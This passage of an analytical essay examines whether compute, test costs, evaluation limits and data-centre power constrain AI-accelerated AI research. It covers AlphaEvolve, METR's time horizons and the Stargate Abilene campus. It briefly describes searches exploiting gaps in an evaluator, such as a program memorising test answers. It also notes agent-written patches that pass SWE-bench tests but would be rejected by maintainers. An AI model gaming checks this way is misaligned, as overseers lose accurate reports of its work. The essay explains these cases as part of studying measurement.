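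Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, replied to that post in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An elasticity of 0.7 would limit software progress to five or six times today's pace, even if a company had trillions of superintelligent researchers. Forethought finds any limit below ten times implausible, because such researchers could think of better ideas, test them on smaller models, end failing experiments early and make all the code more efficient. Trying out an idea at a thousandth of full size has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

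Forethought also doubts that the economists' estimates are reliable enough for this argument. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while the argument is about increases of a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a small survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

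Elasticity estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that companies can't make good use of a sudden influx of labour at first, but later invent ways of working that suit it. Forethought thinks that fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic if the systems have to run experiments to find the best way of working.

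The most important disagreement is over how large experiments need to be. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Forethought concludes that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips doesn't. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that the better algorithm doesn't allow more of those because the company will also use it to make its largest models more capable.

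Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. It fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. But the world total may not reflect what happened inside each company. A company that spends as much on experiments as on its main training run can afford a thousand tests at a thousandth of full size, whether the main run costs $1 million or $1 billion. If the leading companies kept up their spending on experiments in this way, their progress isn't evidence that they could have managed with fewer.

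OpenAI's 2024 computing budget can support either side of this question. The $4.5 billion outside the final runs would pay for 9,000 tests, each costing a thousandth of the final runs' combined cost. OpenAI probably wouldn't spend so much on exploration if skilled researchers could work out the answers without it. On the other hand, if better judgement about what to test made half of that spending unnecessary, OpenAI would free over $2 billion for other experiments.

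Forethought's own interviews with AI researchers, reported in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, give the sceptics some support. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so a lot more labour would not speed up research enormously.

Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and expects compute to become a serious limit only after labour has grown a great deal. Where σ falls in that range seems to matter somewhat earlier, since in the table above a thousand times the labour raises effort 10 times at one end and 32 times at the other. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. (Effective training compute counts better methods as if they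 were extra chips.) It isn't sure that Epoch AI would disagree.

Epoch AI has not shown that an AI laboratory resembles a factory, and Forethought has not shown how small a useful experiment can be. A company could learn more by randomly assigning its researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover. It would still need some very large runs to check that the discoveries work at full scale.

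### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and asks how much AI must have sped up the researchers to cause that.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, which are improvements in method that have the same effect as extra training compute. Suppose the total pace of progress used to be 1, with each supplying 0.5. If the pace doubles to 2 and training compute still supplies 0.5, better methods must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

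Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute for experiments, AI would have to multiply labour by about 4 to 9.

Kwa had made a similar calculation in July, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. With those weights, doubling the speed of R&D requires a labour uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, which is close to the bottom of Cotra's range. The calculation is only a partial check on hers, because the weights came from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also helped Cotra with her modelling.

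Both calculations depend heavily on σ being 1. With equal weights, making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes a labour uplift of 3.2 to 5.8 if σ is 2.58, and 5.4 to 26 if it is 0.7. If σ is 0.5, no uplift is enough, because extra labour alone can never more than double effort. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore some evidence about σ. If AI has made the company's methods improve well over twice as fast without extra compute, labour and compute can't be complements as strong as a σ of 0.5 implies, at least if their weights are about equal. But this inference relies on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic has redacted the evidence for that judgement.

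Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while staff numbers grow about as fast as before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of this, though it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of 10 would be as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every day that passed outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

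Cotra notes that this figure agrees well with the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but their reports came from an informal poll about their own speed, which is weak evidence. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5. The estimates differ partly because Kwa counted only coding agents and because Anthropic's models improved between June and October. If AI also made other research work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's simplest model would give 3.2, which is still only a third of Cotra's figure.

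A smaller acceleration would explain the rest. Cotra's method gives an initial labour uplift of about 2.7, close to Kwa's figure, if progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 (METR's lower estimate), AI caused 80% of the increase, and methods and training compute had previously contributed equally. If the pace of progress doubled instead, the same calculation gives 6.8.

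## AlphaEvolve: what AI can improve depends on the cost of a test

The elasticity σ describes a whole company with one number, but the experiments inside the company differ enormously in how much time and compute they need. Timing a piece of code takes seconds, while testing a new training method on a large model can take weeks and thousands of chips. So far, AI systems working on their own have mostly improved things that can be tested quickly and with little compute.

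Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known of these systems, which searches for better programs by having language models rewrite existing ones and then testing the results.

### How the search works

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person has to give AlphaEvolve instructions, a first program and an evaluator. The first program solves the problem, usually badly. The evaluator is a program that runs any candidate and scores it, for example by how many seconds it took.

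AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop in which it takes some of the better programs from its database and prompts Google's Gemini models to change them. Gemini Flash, the faster model, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies more insightful ones. AlphaEvolve compiles the new programs, scores them and adds the best of the correct ones to the database, where the next round can build on them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language models supplying the mutations.

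AlphaEvolve preserves some variety among its programs. It can run several separate populations, for example, or keep the best short program as well as the best long one. If it kept only the highest scorer, every later program would be a variation on that one, and a different approach that starts off worse would never be developed.

The system's white paper, by Novikov and colleagues (2025), describes a way to reduce the time spent on testing. The user can order the tests by difficulty, and only programs that do well on the easy ones go on to the hard ones. A program that crashes on a tiny input is then never run on a full-sized one, which might take an hour.

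The evaluator has to be right, because the search will find any gap in it. If the evaluator rewards speed and checks answers on only ten inputs, a program that has memorised those ten answers will get the highest score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve writes and tries out the programs, but people may have to put a lot of work into the evaluator.

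### What AlphaEvolve and its successors have improved

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to decide which machine runs which job. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for Borg that frees up an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Novikov and colleagues could easily test such rules on a simulator that replays past workloads.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that a chip runs over and over during training. This kernel multiplies large matrices for Gemini, and AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is a little less than a day in a three-month run. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

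The saving in labour was much larger. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes AlphaEvolve days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also made another widely used kernel, FlashAttention, up to 32.5% faster, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips.

In mathematics, a computer can often check an answer exactly. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

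Signal and Syntax (2026), a news summary site, lists further results that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026. In one, AlphaEvolve improved a model that works out how much each power station should generate, raising the share of its solutions that a real grid could use from 14% to over 88%. daily.dev adds that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models. This gain is far bigger than the 1% for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training efficient.

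Other groups have built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. It also got strong results for its cost with models that anyone can download. This suggests a good evaluator and many attempts can partly make up for a weaker model.

### What $1 million of tests can buy

Suppose a team has $1 million to spend on tests, and one candidate in a thousand is a real improvement. If a test costs $1, the team can try a million candidates and will find about a thousand improvements. If the only test it trusts is a $100,000 pilot run, it can try ten candidates and has about a 1% chance of finding even one improvement.

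When tests are this expensive, the team's choice of ideas matters much more. If better judgement raised the share of good ideas from one in a thousand to one in twenty, ten pilot runs would have a 40% chance of finding an improvement. There is some evidence that models are getting better at this. When Anthropic tested models' next steps after a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the best model's win rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But doing well on this test is still far from being able to choose which ten ideas deserve a pilot run.

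Cheap tests also have to be accurate. Suppose the $1 test passes every real improvement but also passes 1% of the useless changes. Out of a million candidates, about 11,000 will pass, and only 1,000 of those are real. Checking them all with pilot runs would cost $1.1 billion. If the mistakes are random, the team can remove nearly all the false ones by running the $1 test again on the 11,000, for another $11,000. Rerunning the test doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes every time.

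A team can also combine cheap and expensive tests. It could spend $300,000 on $1 tests, $300,000 on $1,000 tests of the best 300 candidates, and $400,000 on pilot runs of the best four. This is much better than ten pilot runs of untested ideas, as long as candidates that do well in a cheap test also tend to do well in an expensive one.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a search of this kind in March 2026. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that his agent tried about 700 changes to the code that trains a small language model. Each test took about five minutes on one chip. Around 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut the time needed to reach the performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. At $2 per chip-hour, 700 tests would cost about $117. If each test had been a $100,000 pilot run, the same search would have cost $70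 million.

One kind of change that counted as an improvement was a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. A new seed can improve a score by luck, but it isn't a better way to train a model. Karpathy found that the improvements added up and were real overall, but a search can easily pick up noise along with them.

Anthropic's code-speed test is almost ideal for an AI agent, because the goal and the correctness checks are fixed and Claude can time its code and try again. In a year, Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times, slightly below a skilled person's result, to about 52 times, far above it. Anthropic considers comparisons with a skilled person more informative than the multiple, which depends on the starting code. AlphaEvolve started from Google's heavily optimised kernel and sped it up by 23%.

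The same property that helps a search also helps reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but notes that they mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

### Why small-scale success needs a large-scale check

The Anthropic agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one also had a number to improve. If the lowest score is the weak model's and the highest is the strong one's, the share of the gap that a method closes is

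(score − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

The two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak and strong models, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong one 80%, those results would mean scores of 64.6% for the researchers and 79.4% for the agents.

The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings with each other. Their compute cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour, which is much less than a researcher is paid. They also had about ten times as many hours as the people, since two researchers working full time for a week put in about 80. The result shows that agents can do a lot of useful searching cheaply, but not that they are better researchers hour for hour.

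It also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production. A search that tries many methods picks the one that happens to suit the models and data it was tested on. Suppose 200 methods are equally good in general, but each one's score varies by about 5 points depending on how well it suits a particular small model. The best of the 200 will score about 14 points above the average, and will do so again if the agents repeat the test on that model. The advantage disappears only when someone tests the method on a different model.

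Size itself can also matter, because a large model may already do what a training method taught a small one, or may respond to the method differently. Testing the method on progressively larger models can catch some of these cases early. If it gains 10 points on a small model, 6 on a model ten times larger and 3 on the next size up, it will probably gain little at full size. But each larger test uses more chips and electricity, so the agents can't repeat an 800-hour search at every size for $18,000.

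Some discoveries made on small models do work on large ones. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, came out of a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible. It was later used to train Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. But nobody could have been sure that Muon would carry over without trying it on larger models.

### Low and high apples

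Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot is cheap and quick, but it can reach only the lower branches. People can reach the whole tree. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples that are still on the tree. The share of apples left is then

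λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Both people and agents pick the low apples in the first term, but only people pick the high ones in the second. Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples and pick those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If r_H is 1 per $1 million, the share of apples picked is:

| Spending | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 38% | 10% | 38% |
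| $300,000 | 57% | 26% | 57% |
| $1 million | 60% | 63% | 79% |
| $2 million | 60% | 86% | 92% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but they run out of apples they can reach. The best plan is to spend the first $260,000 on agents and the rest on people. The switch comes before the agents have picked every low apple, because few are left by then and a person can search the whole tree.

The usual economic models treat AI either as a tool that makes people more productive or as a supply of additional researchers, and in both cases better AI permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, a new generation of agents produces a one-time jump, after which people continue at their old rate. Running the same agent a second time doesn't double the gain. Progress may still look smooth because new models come out often and human discoveries create new low-hanging apples.

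In the example, people overtake agents once spending reaches about $916,000. Cunningham and Shetty suggest using this crossing point to measure how good an agent is. It would double if the agents could reach 84% of the apples instead of 60%. Cunningham and Shetty also give two loose estimates of how much professional work an agent could match in March 2026, about a week and about a month.

Their best evidence is the nanoGPT speedrun, the competition that produced Muon. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon cut it by 21%, and an idea borrowed from computer vision cut it by 8%. By contrast, one AI system gained about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another gained about 0.9% by combining two chip operations. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since its contributions came after people had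 already found many of the big improvements. But in several benchmarks, agents also found surface-level speed-ups and missed new algorithms.

There are also signs that agents can do better than this. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover, which keeps training its model during the search, produced a kernel for the protein-folding program AlphaFold that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The expert engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best people's, "but executed better".

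Anthropic is more optimistic about how many improvements agents can make. It argues that major new ideas come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as developers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, most improvements are within agents' reach. But making something larger is often the expensive step, and even an agent that can fix every fault within minutes has to wait for the next large run to see what breaks.

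This points to a weakness in the apple-picking model, whose equation treats progress as purely a matter of thinking. An improvement can be out of reach because nobody has thought of it, or because testing it takes too much time or compute. A smarter agent helps with the first problem, but only faster or smaller tests, more compute or better predictions help with the second. Cunningham and Shetty do put most of the apples in pre-training high on the tree, partly because it takes so long to find out whether a change works at scale. They also acknowledge that scarce compute for experiments is a separate bottleneck.

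The model can also produce self-sustaining acceleration. If the improvements that agents find go into the next generation of agents, that generation can find harder improvements. Progress keeps accelerating as long as each doubling of the agents' ability leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. This requires many improvements that are only slightly too hard for the current agents, and nobody knows how many of these exist.

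### The cost of testing finished agents

Developers also have to test the agents themselves. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports testing nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts, for about $40,000. That is about $1.84 per attempt, which is very little for a company with a computing budget in the billions. But the total is a significant expense for a university group, and longer tasks cost more per attempt.

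Agents can fail at a task one day and complete it the next, so one attempt at each task isn't enough to measure their success rate. If an agent succeeds on half of 100 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 1 point takes 10,000 attempts, which cost about $18,000 at $1.84 each or $1 million at $100 each.

The longest tests therefore often consist of a single attempt. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that it has become common to give an agent one long real-world task, let it try once and describe what it did, and that many such tests have been published without their cost. One success shows that the agent can do the task but not how reliably, since an agent that succeeds one time in twenty may happen to do so on its first try.

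Comparing agents that spend different amounts is difficult too, because an agent may score higher just because it ran for longer. METR (2026) points out that comparing an agent with a person requires measuring their spending in a common unit, such as dollars. On most tasks today, the returns to extra spending diminish sooner for agents than for people. A test that stops early can therefore make agents look better relative to people than a longer test would.

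Automatic scoring keeps all of this affordable, but it can be wrong. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes. Maintainers can judge the changes better than the tests can, but their time costs far more than running a test.

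### When a person needs days to set the standard

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, so METR pays experts to do the tasks. This gets expensive as tasks get longer. If an expert charges $100 an hour, three attempts at a one-hour task cost $300, and three attempts at a one-month task cost about $50,000.

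The January 2026 version of the measure, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), used 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest, so the results for the best models were imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

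The human times affect the horizons much more than they affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

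The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

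METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, and Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI models can manage doubles roughly every four months. By mid-2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

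At that rate, timing people on the tasks could soon become too slow to keep up with AI. The horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, and after about five and a half more doublings, in early 2028, it would reach 690 hours, or about four months of full-time work. From then on, a person would need longer to do one task at the limit of AI's ability than the four months that limit takes to double. METR could estimate the human times instead, or divide long tasks into parts, but neither would be as convincing as watching someone do the whole task.

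For some purposes, METR doesn't need to measure how people work without AI. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a script that further trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, a requirement that had undermined METR's earlier trials. But the design only compares one model with another, and it relies on a task where progress is easy to measure.

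Some of METR's new tasks have no such measure. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But people still have to design the tests that show whether an agent's work is good, and a search like AlphaEvolve's can't start until they do.

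## The Abilene data centre: electricity as a limit on experiments

Once people have designed an experiment, they still need chips to run it and electricity to power the chips. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, a summary of Oracle's September 2026 earnings call, OpenAI trained the model GPT-6 Astra at a campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle owns the chips there, OpenAI uses them, and a company called Crusoe constructs the buildings. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI data centres.

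### Energy and capacity

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount used by running at that rate for an hour. Data centres pay for electricity by the megawatt-hour, but the number of megawatts a site can draw limits how many chips it can run at once.

Suppose an experiment runs on 10,000 chips for a week, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The experiment draws 14 MW and uses about 2,350 MWh, which costs about $140,000 at $60 per MWh. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each costs about $5 million, so the electricity costs less than 3% as much as the rent. Even at ten times the price, the electricity would cost far less than the rent. But the experiment can't run at a site that doesn't have 14 MW to spare, whatever the developer is willing to pay.

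Electricity for the whole campus would also cost little compared with building it. Running Abilene at its planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (GW) for a year would take about $630 million of electricity at $60 per MWh. That is 2% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives as the cost of building and equipping the campus.

Only 824 MW of the campus's 1.2 GW is IT power, the part that reaches the computers. Most of the rest goes to cooling. The campus has about 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, so it needs about 3 kW per chip. At that rate, a 10,000-chip experiment would use 30 MW. But each chip does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100, Nvidia's older chip.

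### What Crusoe promised and delivered

Crusoe began construction in June 2024. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to connect power to the first two buildings by the middle of that year and to finish the other six by mid-2026. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when the buildings actually came into use:

| Buildings | Crusoe's date in March 2025 | Fully operational | Total IT power |
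|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half of 2025 (power on) | Late September 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | First half of 2025 (power on) | Late December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | Mid-2026 | Late May 2026 | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By September 10, 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | About November 1, 2026 | 824 MW |

Oracle has confirmed the 618 MW, but in September it gave no date for the last two buildings. The date for those is a guess based on how long an earlier building took.

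Crusoe (2026) says it built the first two buildings and connected their power in under a year, although installing and starting all the chips took months longer. These buildings had a head start because the site, originally planned for cryptocurrency mining, already had a 200 MW substation, which Epoch AI considers large enough for both. The other six buildings needed a new 1 GW substation.

In March 2026, Oracle called any claim that Abilene's planned capacity was late "inaccurate". Later that month, Crusoe said the second phase would be completed at the end of 2026, about half a year later than its original date.

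Cooling equipment and ordinary building work probably contributed to that delay at least as much as electricity did. The new substation was close to completion in January 2026, and Crusoe finished a gas-fired power plant on the site that month. But in March, building 6 still had no chillers, the machines that cool the chips, and in late July, workers were still fitting out buildings 5 to 8.

Even people who follow the site closely have disagreed about how much of it was running. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW of total power. Five days later, after a post by Oracle, Epoch AI's *Changelog* lowered the estimate to about 0.3 GW. In June, Oracle said it had delivered 42% of the campus, while Crusoe counted only two of the eight buildings as operational. Forecasts of AI progress that rely on announced capacity can easily be off by several months.

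Electricity mattered more for an expansion of about 600 MW that OpenAI dropped in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* cites a report that power for the extra buildings was about a year away, and that Nvidia would be selling its newer Rubin chips by then. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) instead attributes the decision to long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Both accounts could be right, since a building full of older chips is harder to finance if it has to wait a year for power. Microsoft has since taken the neighbouring site, where Crusoe is adding a 900 MW power plant and expects to turn on the first building in mid-2027.

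### Experiments, training runs and paying users

A data centre can use the same chips for experiments, for final training runs and for answering users. When all the chips are busy, using more of them for one purpose leaves fewer for the others. Oracle said that customers were using 97.9% of the AI chips in its cloud. When contracts for older chips ran out, it renewed them or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper with age, so the price increase is good evidence of a shortage, though it doesn't show whether chips or power are scarcer.

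Suppose OpenAI uses 200,000 of Abilene's 400,000 chips for a final training run and 150,000 to serve users. The other 50,000 can run five 10,000-chip experiments at once. If user demand grows by 20%, serving it takes another 30,000 chips, which leaves enough for only two experiments. When the training run ends, its chips can run 20 more. The real split isn't public, and OpenAI also has chips elsewhere, but experiments are probably the easiest work to postpone because no customer is waiting for them. A company that keeps postponing them will have fewer improvements to put into its next model, which is presumably why OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on work other than final training runs and serving users.

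Construction delays also reduce the number of experiments OpenAI can run. Two buildings at Abilene hold about 100,000 chips. If they open two months late, OpenAI loses 144 million chip-hours, enough for about 86 of the week-long experiments above.

### How long new capacity takes

Research agents can change a program and test it in minutes, but the equipment that would give them more chips takes months or years:

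| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| One test in Karpathy's automated search | 5 minutes |
| Optimising a kernel with AlphaEvolve | Days |
| Permit for Abilene's gas plant | 6 days |
| Building the gas plant | 13 months |
| First Abilene building, from land clearing to full operation | 16 months |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | 2 to 7 years |
| Delivery of a combined-cycle gas turbine | Up to 7 years |

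Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centres, gives the figures for the gas plant's construction in its profile *Stargate Abilene*, and those for the permit, grid connections and turbines in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The figures for grid connections and turbines are the upper ends of ranges, and a site with a strong grid connection nearby can get power much faster.

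Texas approved the gas plant's permit in less than a week, but building the plant took longer than Claude took to improve from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's code-speed test.

The wait for turbines is partly the result of a business decision. Combined-cycle turbines, which drive most large gas plants, come mainly from three manufacturers. These companies lost money when a boom in gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s, and Cleanview reports that they don't plan to expand production much this time. Because of the wait, Crusoe bought smaller turbines based on jet engines. Other developers did the same, and the wait for the smaller turbines grew too. Better AI could help engineers design a turbine or run a factory, but manufacturers would still have to choose to risk their money on new production lines.

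Software can also speed up some of the work of connecting to the grid. Before connecting a large data centre, engineers have to calculate whether power lines and transformers can carry the extra load. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) mentions ThinkLabs AI, a company that helps utilities find more capacity on their existing grids. Finding it might spare a data centre years of waiting, but new lines still have to be built where the existing ones are full.

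### Getting more from the same megawatts

Newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that Stargate's next Texas site, 20 km from Abilene, will have the computing power of 3.6 million H100s on 1,400 MW of IT power. Abilene has the equivalent of about 1 million H100s on 824 MW, so Shackelford would do about 2.1 times as much computation per watt.

That is a big improvement, but developers want their compute to grow faster. If compute triples every year, as Kwa assumed in one of his calculations, it grows ninefold in two years. Even if the new chips do 2.1 times as much per watt by then, the company needs about 4.3 times as much power. It could also avoid waiting for a new connection by replacing the chips at an old site, but it would give up working chips that it could still rent out at a good price.

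Software can save power much sooner. A scheduling rule as good as the one AlphaEvolve found for Google would free 0.7% of Abilene's chips, or 2,800, as soon as engineers installed it. AI can speed up this kind of saving the most, because agents can test changes on existing chips without any new construction. But a 0.7% gain is tiny compared with a new campus, so agents would have to find many such gains.

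### Smaller sites and flexible demand

Developers can also spread their work over several sites. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects lagged behind. One such site could run the 14 MW experiment above.

Spreading work across several sites works well for separate experiments, which don't need to exchange data while they run. The chips in one large training run have to share their results constantly, and a slow link can leave thousands of them idle. Oracle packs its largest clusters, including the one at Abilene, within a radius of two kilometres to keep these delays short. Better training methods could reduce how often distant chips need to communicate. AI agents could help find such methods, but somebody would have to test the methods on large runs across several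 sites.

Another option is to use less electricity when the grid is short of it. Utilities must have enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, so a data centre that can pause during those hours is easier to connect. An experiment can save its progress and continue later, whereas a person waiting for an answer from ChatGPT would notice the delay. Pausing experiments for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1% of their running time, which is worthwhile if the alternative is to wait years for a full connection. AI agents can write the software that pauses and restarts the work, but the utility still has to agree to the arrangement.

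Stopping thousands of chips at once can also damage equipment, because power demand drops suddenly. Malik (2026) reports that rapid swings in demand are making batteries, generators and cooling systems at AI data centres malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. To avoid this, the software would have to reduce the load gradually, and the site might need extra batteries.

### Building a power plant on the site

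OpenAI's partners have invested heavily in generating their own electricity. At Abilene, Crusoe installed 360 MW of gas turbines and ordered more. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Oracle has described the plant as backup for a campus that mainly uses the grid. Cleanview thinks the turbines may have been the main supply for training until the full grid connection was ready.

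The gas plants are expensive. Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, while a typical building without chips costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt. One gigawatt runs about 333,000 of Abilene's chips, which would bring in about $8.8 billion a year if each rented for $3 an hour, so the extra cost is roughly one year's rent. A gas plant may well be worth the money if it lets a campus open two years sooner, but it probably isn't if it saves only a few months.

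It is still unclear how much time Stargate has saved by using on-site power. Around the time Crusoe started at Abilene, Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses grid power. By Cleanview's count, the campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. This comparison shows that on-site power isn't always faster, but a developer in Northern Virginia might have waited years for the same grid connection.

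On-site power plants also need fuel and permits. Stargate's campus in New Mexico is supposed to run on gas-powered fuel cells, but the state's land office rejected a pipeline for them. Oracle sent the developer a formal notice over energy delays in September (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). According to Axios, Cleanview counts 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, that are meant to generate their own power. The energy investor Jigar Shah expects that much of the capacity announced for off-grid sites will never be built.

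Local politics can delay both grid and on-site power. In August 2026, the governor of Texas told regulators and the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving data centre connections until ERCOT had audited its queue, as Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. About 300 large projects faced possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In September, the governor extended the pause to environmental permits, which on-site gas plants also need. Regulators resumed reviewing those permits in November after ERCOT finished its audit, but Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reports that the governor-elect has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

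## Gemini Robotics: testing robot arms in simulation and on real machines

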